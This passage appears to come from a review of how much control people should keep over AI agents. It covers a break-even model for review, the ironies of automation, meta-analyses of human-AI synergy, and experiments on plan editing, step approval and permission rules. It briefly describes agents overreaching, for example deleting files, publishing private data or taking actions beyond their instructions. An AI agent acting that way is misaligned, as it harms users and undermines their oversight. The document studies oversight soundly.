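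The formula implies that correcting errors early, through step-by-step approval, helps only if the official leaves most steps alone. In the ten-step report, each step is right 95% of the time, which is above the 0.83 threshold. A reviewer with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 would lower the accuracy of each step to 88%, and the chance that the whole report is right would fall from 60% to about 28%. Reviewing only the finished report, at the same rates, would raise that chance to 74%. If the official changed steps only on good evidence, and so spoiled one right step in a hundred, step-by-step approval would give about 70%. Step-by-step approval could overtake final review if errors were easier to spot at each step than in a polished draft, which is plausible for a wrong price table.

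### What the model leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight. Suppose each of the agent's errors costs the city ten times as much as one the official introduces, perhaps because the agent occasionally misplaces a decimal point while the official only rounds badly. With the same *d* and *f*, the break-even accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.98. At 95% accuracy, the review would leave more errors in the report but greatly reduce their total cost.

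Checking also takes the reviewer's time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts about companies' financial statements and could look up the original figures one line at a time. It checked more as the stated error rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so this all-or-nothing approach lost little. An official with a long report and one afternoon to review it would probably do better to check the few figures that could change the recommendation.

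Many products of joint work have no single right answer. If the official moves the section on air quality to the front, nobody can tell whether that improves or harms the report without knowing what its readers want. A test would need readers' preferences or graders' marks instead of a count of errors, and readers might disagree about whether control had helped.

Another assumption of the formula is that everyone knows what counts as right. An agent might score 95% on a test of bus economics and still be wrong most of the time about which bus suits this council, because only the official knows that the council promised residents a quieter night service. The agent's *p* on that question is low, and the official's *d* is close to 1. Private information like this is the strongest reason to expect control to help even when the agent is very capable, although the official could tell the agent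 some of it in one sentence at the start.

### How accuracy varies within one workplace

The value of *p* depends on the task, so an organisation cannot look up a single value for its agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

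If these rates were values of *p*, and a reviewer had the same *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 for both tasks, a review would add about 3 percentage points to the monitoring and 35 to the serving code. In practice, *d* and *f* would also differ between the tasks. Serving code that fails to run is easy to spot, but an agent that overlooks a problem in a training run may leave nothing for the reviewer to notice. A review is therefore more promising when the success rate is low, but its value also depends on how easy the failures are to see.

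Success also depends on the length of the task. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise could come from better agents, better choices of task, or both. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

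### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A reviewer's ability to catch errors can decline as the machine improves. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers who considered operators unreliable tried to eliminate them, but left them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Operators had to watch the automatic system and, when it failed, take over or call someone who could.

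Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner again, and may also lack a sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during a sudden failure can't prepare this way, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

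When very little happens, even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check decisions that had been given to a computer because their own judgement was not good enough. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

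In the break-even model, this means *d* falls as *p* rises. If *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.25 while *f* stays at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.71. Reviewing the work of an agent with 80% accuracy would then make it slightly worse instead of slightly better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so checking highly accurate output can become more expensive. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate.

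Part of Bainbridge's argument applies well to office work. She worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills as manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A transport department whose agent writes every report could end up with officials who have never built a cost comparison. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of declining skill and vigilance among people who use AI, and describe experienced developers who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. But an official, unlike a pilot who has to stabilise an aircraft, can put a doubtful report aside until the next day. Bainbridge concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure.

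She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. If they had to monitor the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. The department could also have officials write an occasional report themselves. That report might be worse than the agent's, but writing it would help them judge the agent's later reports.

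About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" for a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply the term to the way human factors engineers rely on training, procedures and design. An example would be adding another approval screen because officials have stopped reading the existing ones.

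### From controlling steps to setting goals

If agents become more accurate and reviewers less practised, control over each step should lose much of its value. A recent experiment supports the idea that it can be sensible to divide work so that people are less involved. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a person each had one marker in a small maze, and they won together as soon as either marker reached the target. On each turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction.

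Three of the four language models could solve almost every maze alone. They nearly always began by moving their own marker when the two routes were equal or theirs was shorter, but involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone and was not selective in this way. The human players were four of the paper's authors, so this was a small demonstration. The language models could also see the whole map and work out from it who was better placed. An agent writing a bus report cannot see what the official knows, and may not realise that it should ask.

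Another view is that control remains valuable but moves to a higher level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and when there are too many decisions, the person ends up approving them without proper review. Setting objectives works at a much larger scale, but the person sees harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these roles according to what is at stake.

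In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners agreed that people currently approve AI output directly, and many expected to move towards monitoring it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) similarly suggests that researchers who delegate more may spend more time setting goals and checking results. OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement, and they credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent AI model. But they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

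That doubt matters because "setting goals" covers two activities. Choosing which experiment to run takes skill, and an agent could become better at it than a person. Deciding how much the city should pay for quieter streets depends on what residents and councillors want. An agent might predict their answer, but they can still change their minds. The case for moving control to goals is therefore most durable where the goals express preferences.

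Even then, the official can't set the goals once and leave. If people discover what they want partly by seeing results, as Weiss argues, they need to see some of the work to choose well. Weiss also warns that people who delegate a task may simply accept what comes back, and recommends reviewing at least a sample of the output. Greater volume is another reason to keep checking. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to a review agency triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. Better AI weakens the case for approving every step, but there are still good reasons to control the goals and inspect some of the steps.

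### Reasons for control that do not depend on quality

An organisation may want people in control even when they do not improve the product. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. People can also be held responsible for decisions. If a council closes a bus route because of a faulty report, residents can demand an explanation from an official, who can lose their job over the decision. Some laws require a person to be responsible however capable the machine is. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence surveillance case in which national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, so they cannot simply monitor the system.

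An agent's work can also be unsafe even when the product is good. An agent could write an excellent report but delete files or publish private data along the way, and a grader who saw only the report would give it full marks. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also include judgements about justice and fairness, such as whether a cheaper timetable would leave night-shift workers without a bus.

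People may also benefit from having control over their work. Bainbridge describes monitoring as "very boring but very responsible", and mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching it to manual. She cites preliminary research that linked controllable processes with lower stress, better health and a greater feeling of achievement. These were correlations, and good automation, as well as manual work, could make a process controllable.

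These reasons require different kinds of control. To prevent irreversible harm, the official needs a way to stop the agent and a block on dangerous actions, but does not need to approve every paragraph. To take responsibility for the recommendation, they need enough time and information to understand it, and the authority to reject it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. An official who has to sign forty reports a day is in that position even if they can reject any of them, because they don't have time to understand each one.

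## Meta-analyses: people with AI against either alone

The break-even model implies that the same reviewer can improve the work of a weak AI system and worsen the work of a strong one. Hundreds of experiments provide relevant evidence because they scored people working with and without AI. A meta-analysis pools such experiments to estimate an average effect and to find moderators, which are features of the experiments associated with larger or smaller effects.

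### The 2024 benchmark

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which left 106 experiments from 74 papers. These gave 370 effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions or measures. Few of the experiments used generative AI. Typically, a model classified an image or text and a person then chose the answer.

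The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74), which is clear augmentation. But they did worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because statistical tests suggested publication bias in favour of experiments in which AI helped people. The tests showed no sign of such bias for synergy.

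Results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, the combinations did worse than the better party by 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text, the combinations did better by 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, though the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine work that needs insight with routine filling-in, so each party has something to do well. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, also found small but consistent gains when people worked with generative AI on creative tasks. The bus report is a creation task that includes decisions, such as which price table to trust, so neither average clearly applies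 to it.

### A review run by AI agents

Meta-analyses soon go out of date because updating them by hand takes so much work. For the follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues built AI agents that repeat the search on a schedule and recalculate the averages. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, run of 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
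| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Synergy | *g* = −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | *g* = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

The first search, in June 2026, covered two databases and the studies in twelve earlier reviews. At each update, an agent looks up every paper that cites or is cited by an included paper. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks that each paper is peer-reviewed and screens its abstract. Another, GPT-6 Astra, reads the full text, decides whether the paper qualifies and extracts the numbers.

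A model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then audits a random sample of 30 papers at each step. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full texts, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the disagreements to borderline cases and to papers that the auditor could not open. They also checked 30 papers per step themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Samples this small could miss a fair number of mistakes. If one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about a fifth of the time.

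The more serious limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come with a score for the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of the data therefore show whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI. Removing eight outlying experiments also shrinks the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, though it stays clearly negative. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which is another sign that the average may be too high.

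The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show a decline, because the two figures cover different tasks and different AI. In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. That rise seemed to point to further improvement, but generative AI has not brought it.

### Who is stronger alone

In the 2024 review, the result depended most clearly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Thomas Malone, one of the review's authors, told MIT Sloan that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

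Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a more exact explanation. They consider yes-or-no judgements that a person and an AI each make before someone combines them. If the final answer always follows the two when they agree, whether the joint answers are more accurate than either alone depends only on the disagreements, where exactly one of the two is right. They prove that when the AI is more accurate overall, the joint answers are better than either alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overriding the AI. When the person is more accurate, the joint answers are better if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when deferring to the AI.

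Campagner and colleagues compared this with data from seven clinical studies. Doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. An override in the table means the doctor kept their first answer, correct or incorrect, when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
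| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the first four studies, the AI was stronger than the doctors, fewer than half of the overrides were right, and there was no synergy. Doctors were slightly stronger in the other three, where most overrides were right and the combination beat both. In all seven, switching to the AI's answer helped doctors more often than it hurt them. This helps explain why people with AI so often do better than people alone, even where they do worse than the AI.

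The counts behind the table also give real values for the break-even model. On the knee scans, doctors fixed 66% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the break-even threshold was about 77% accuracy. The AI was right 80% of the time, so giving doctors the final decision lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. On the colorectal videos, doctors fixed 42% of the errors but changed only 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. That puts the threshold at 88%, well above the AI's 73%, and the doctors raised accuracy by about seven points over the AI alone.

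In the four failures that Campagner and colleagues report, doctors lost accuracy mostly by resisting correct advice from the AI, and less by overrelying on it. They kept a wrong first answer against correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 169 times. These counts fit resistance better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and doctors may treat a tool they know from daily work differently.

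*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a similar result with a more recent model. Clinicians working on difficult kidney cases had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a correct answer, so they probably did worse than GPT-5 alone mainly because they passed over good suggestions.

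All the moderator effects are associations across experiments. Nobody assigned tasks at random to a strong or a weak AI, and experiments with a strong AI may differ in other ways, such as who took part. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, and they did not list relative strength in their preregistration, the public plan they filed before the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, they treat differences between categories as descriptive because the categories overlap and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Relative strength still deserves more weight than the other moderators, because its effect is large and the arithmetic of overrides explains it.

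### Division of labour and explanations

A person and an AI can also split a task in advance, so that each does the part it is better at. Only three experiments in the 2024 review tried this. Their four effect sizes average 0.22 in favour of synergy, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they establish very little. But the arrangements themselves are instructive:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
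- An AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to a person. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote unaided (5.8).

People made the final decision on every item only in the summary experiment, the only one of the three without synergy. The therapists controlled an input to the decision, and in the image experiment people decided only the cases they received. Three experiments on different tasks are not enough to establish that giving people the final decision prevented synergy, but they show that people can improve a result without making the final decision on every item.

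Explanations made no measurable difference to average synergy, which was −0.25 when the AI explained its output and −0.21 when it did not. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 370 effect sizes and found that in most experiments participants never learned whether their answers were right. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

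Synergy averaged −0.31 when people had explanations without feedback and 0.30 when they had both, although the second figure comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. This remains a hypothesis, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. If it is right, the transport official will have difficulty learning when to trust the agent's explanations, because years may pass before anyone knows whether its fuel forecast was accurate.

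### How little control varied

Both averages compare people and AI working together with one of them working alone, so they don't measure the effect of giving people more or less control. A meta-analysis could still compare levels of control across experiments if it recorded them. The coding scheme of the 2024 review covers explanations, type of participant and division of labour, but not who made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues mention only in their discussion that people made that decision in more than 95% of the systems. The text of *AutoAnalysis* doesn't mention a category for who made the final decision either.

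Berger and colleagues partly filled this gap by coding what the AI did in each case. It offered one answer for 283 of the 370 effect sizes, offered several for 85, and carried out its answer unless the person vetoed it for two. The other 368 therefore fall in the lower half of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, where nothing happens without the person's approval. In only eight cases could people ask for help when they wanted it, and all the experiments took place in a laboratory or online. The averages in the 2024 review therefore apply to an AI that advises while a person decides, and not to an agent that does most of the work while a person can stop, redirect or undo it.

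### From the average to a single case

The 2024 review's negative average for synergy comes from comparing each combination with whichever party turned out to be better, which an organisation may not know beforehand. An organisation deciding whether to take people out of the process needs the comparison with the AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues report in their supplement. The combinations did better than the AI alone by 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. In these experiments, always leaving the AI to work alone would therefore not have raised average performance, and might have lowered it.

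That average combines very different results. Combinations scored 0.53 below the AI alone where the AI was stronger and 2.20 above it where people were stronger. Even on decision tasks scored by accuracy, where losses were more common than gains, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) showed synergy. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate its own agent is and how its own reviewers affect correct and incorrect output.

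Averages are even less informative when they come from few studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. In the two that scored diagnosis and patient management together, clinicians with AI scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without it. But the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher.

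The experiments also leave out cases in which people may matter most. The 2024 review included only experiments in which the AI could do the task alone, which excludes work that needs both parties. Most experiments measured average accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved can make sense if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Giving people less control is also only one possible remedy when they spoil good output, since feedback on past decisions might make them more selective.

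### Old models in new papers

*AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer current. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 medical publications in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. In early 2023, studies were published an average of about 4 months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, the average gap was 18 months. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint (a paper released before peer review) tested one that was 3 months old.

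Slow research explains little of this difference. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other designs, though this group included only 22 trials. Researchers could therefore narrow the gap by choosing newer models.

The problem extends beyond medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the median paper evaluating language models tested models well behind the best available at the time. On a common index of capability, the gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. They caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) also points out that a model's age does not show whether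 a mechanism is durable.

The condition on overrides, for example, holds for any model, but the accuracy figures used in it change with each release. As AI becomes stronger than people at more tasks, more tasks will fall into the group where combinations have done worse than the AI alone. But newer agents could also make their evidence easier to check, which would help people override fewer correct answers. The pooled results don't show which effect will be larger.

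## Experiments that vary control over algorithms and agents

The experiments behind the meta-analyses rarely varied how much control people had. A smaller group of experiments kept the AI the same and varied what people could do to its work. The early ones used a forecasting model and simple automation, and those from 2025 and 2026 used agents that book flights, build spreadsheets or act on someone's accounts.

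### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

People often abandon a forecasting algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they had some control over them. Participants predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 high school students from nine facts about each. They could use the predictions of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

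The first study was a laboratory experiment with 288 people. When they had to use all the model's forecasts unchanged or not use it at all, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People with an adjustable model also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it.

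The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In the second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when it was fixed, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so a limit of 2 left almost no room to correct it, and people with that limit adjusted by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some control without needing much. A further study found a similar effect for another person's forecasts, which 21% of participants chose when they were fixed and 41% when they were adjustable.

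In the third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts, so nobody could reject the model. People who could change its forecasts freely were more satisfied but less accurate than those who could not change them. In a second round, people chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles with limited adjustment, 18.2 with the unchanged model, 20.3 with free adjustment and 24.5 for people working without the model. These averages partly reflect who chose each method. However, people randomly offered the option of limited adjustment made smaller errors overall than those randomly offered free adjustment.

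Control therefore made people more willing to use a model that forecast better than they did, but it also let them make the model's forecasts worse. A transport department that already requires its officials to use an agent would gain little from the first effect and would still risk the second. But the task excluded one of the best reasons for giving people control, because the participants and the model used the same nine facts. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

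The third study also found that having control for a time can make people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been unable to adjust it had received no feedback on their own forecasting, which may have left them overconfident in their forecasts.

Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019), in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, studied what people do when automation gets something wrong. People can run it again or fix the result by hand, and their choice may depend on the automation's accuracy and its controllability, meaning how easily they can modify its output. In a game-like task with 750 online participants, high controllability kept satisfaction constant even when the automation was very inaccurate. Although manual control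 was much slower than automation, participants strongly preferred it, even when the manual controls were very poor.

### Editing an agent's plan and steering its actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a more detailed experiment with an agent based on a language model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some of the 248 participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the rest had to accept it. Some participants could steer the execution by approving each action before it was carried out, asking for a change or specifying a different action. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, with control over the plan, the execution, both or neither.

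He and colleagues graded the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered every requirement in full detail. The agent's own plans averaged 3.8, compared with 3.6 for people who controlled only the plan and 3.7 for those who controlled both stages. Editing thus made the plans slightly worse overall, and the difference was statistically significant.

The next table gives the share of correct results for each task. A result counted as correct even if the agent took harmless extra steps, such as an additional flight search.

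| Task | No control | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make two currency trades | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Pay off a credit card | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Set and change alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| 5. Book return flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

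The four averages did not differ significantly. But people with control over both stages did better than the agent alone on tasks 1, 3 and 6, where it succeeded less than half the time, and worse on tasks 2, 4 and 5, where it succeeded at least 78% of the time. Most of these differences are not statistically reliable individually, but together they fit the break-even model. The average therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. He and colleagues deliberately chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones, and a set with more tasks like setting alarms would have made control look harmful.

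The currency task shows how editing a plan can help. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the agent's plan put both trades in one step. The software turned each step into one action, so it left out the second trade. People who could edit the plan could split the step in two, and 10% to 13% of them got the right result. People who controlled only the execution could not add the missing trade, and none of them succeeded.

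In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 on weekday mornings, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan was already perfect, so editing could only make it worse. Among people who controlled only the plan, its average grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Among those who controlled both the plan and the execution, the grade fell to 4.8 and correct results to 82%. People who could steer only the execution still got 89% right.

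In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan did not help. People who could steer the execution could reject the itinerary, and their success rate rose from 6% to 23%. This was the only task where He and colleagues found that steering significantly improved the result. The bus report could also fail in either planning or execution. The official needs to be able to change the plan if it leaves out a comparison of maintenance costs, and to step in during the work if the agent opens the wrong price table.

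Even where control helped, more than three-quarters of the people who could have rejected the wrong itinerary still ended up with a wrong result. This may be partly because the plans looked convincing. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones to produce a correct outcome. People who could edit were no better overall at telling whether to trust a plan, and neither kind of control changed people's trust in the agent, as measured by a standard questionnaire.

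Both kinds of control added to people's workload. Editing plans affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and steering the execution affected ratings of effort. People were also less confident about the stage they controlled. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could steer the execution changed at least one action. In this experiment, people did a fair amount of extra work for little or no average gain.

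The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so the size of these effects is dated. Even with a perfect plan, it failed about a third of the time, nearly always because it got a detail wrong, such as choosing the wrong itinerary, or didn't produce a valid action. A current model would probably make far fewer such errors on tasks this simple, which would leave people with less to fix and more correct work to spoil. On harder tasks, a current agent might still fail often enough for control to help. The software also limited how much control could help, since people could not return to the plan once execution had started. He and colleagues suggest letting people revise the plan and its execution together.

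### Plans and pauses in newer agents

Many coding agents now have a "plan mode", in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it changes anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each person did one task with the plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. People either made a household budget and a weekly schedule, or used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

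The finished spreadsheets were similar. In the budget task, for example, the median spreadsheet had 9 features (such as particular kinds of expense) with the plan mode and 10.5 without it. After using the plan mode, 22 of the 24 people were very satisfied with their spreadsheet, compared with 23 after using the other agent. Kumar and colleagues counted what the spreadsheets contained but had no one grade them, so they could have missed differences in accuracy or usefulness.

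The plan mode did change when people explained what they wanted. It asked clarifying questions before starting, and people answered 88 of the 99. They stated 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's work, compared with 41% without the plan mode. They made fewer corrections afterwards but took longer (10.4 minutes on average, against 8.8). Weiss's argument that people discover what they want by seeing results may help explain why the early questions did not lead to noticeably different spreadsheets. People without the plan mode arrived at about the same number of requirements by correcting a first version, which takes little effort in a ten-minute task.

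Most people preferred the plan mode, although they made little use of the control it offered. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly, yet 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange its steps. Kumar and colleagues note that Kazemitabaar and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with data analysis tools: extra ways to steer the AI increased people's sense of control but not their performance. Kumar and colleagues argue that unused controls can still improve the collaboration. Such controls may improve the experience, but this experiment gives no evidence that they improve the resulting work.

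Not everyone shared this preference. People who gave many requirements at the start enjoyed the immediate agent more, and those doing data-analysis tasks were less enthusiastic about planning than those building a budget or schedule. The tutorials may also have influenced people's opinions, because the one for the plan mode demonstrated its special features, while the other had none to show.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of control closer to step-by-step approval. Its spreadsheet agent, Pista, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can then question the step, correct it or try an alternative while keeping the original. Sixteen people used Pista for one financial task and a version without these features for another. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Flash.

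People met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it. With so few participants and such widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points or more in either direction. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in the agent's work influenced task outcomes, but these scores do not show it. They have better evidence that people understood the work, because those who had used Pista mentioned more of the agent's steps and formulas when asked to explain what it had done.

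Pista's users also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 had a stronger sense of owning the result. Their instructions were less than half as long, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They noticed slightly more problems per session (2.1 on average, compared with 1.8), but this did not clearly raise their scores. One participant trusted Pista more, so felt less need to check thoroughly. If many users reacted this way, greater control could lead to less oversight.

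*Task-State Governance* (2026) found a more favourable result when it tested an agent that operates software through its ordinary screens and buttons. One version, TaskVM, let people pause the agent, edit its goal and resume, while the other took instructions through conversation. People using TaskVM felt better able to stop and redirect the agent, and they got everything right 57.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the conversational version. Their confidence was about 70% with both versions, so TaskVM's users were less overconfident only because they were right more often.

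That 12-point difference would be valuable if it held up, but *Task-State Governance* reports the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy as a description of the data, not as an established effect. The experiment also had people pause, edit and resume in every task, so it tested the effects of using these controls, not whether people would choose to use them at the right moment.

### Approving actions or setting rules

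An agent can complete a task correctly and still do things the user never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways to prevent this. The 113 participants, who had no professional background in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. One group approved or refused every action. Another had an AI model review the actions for them. The last group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

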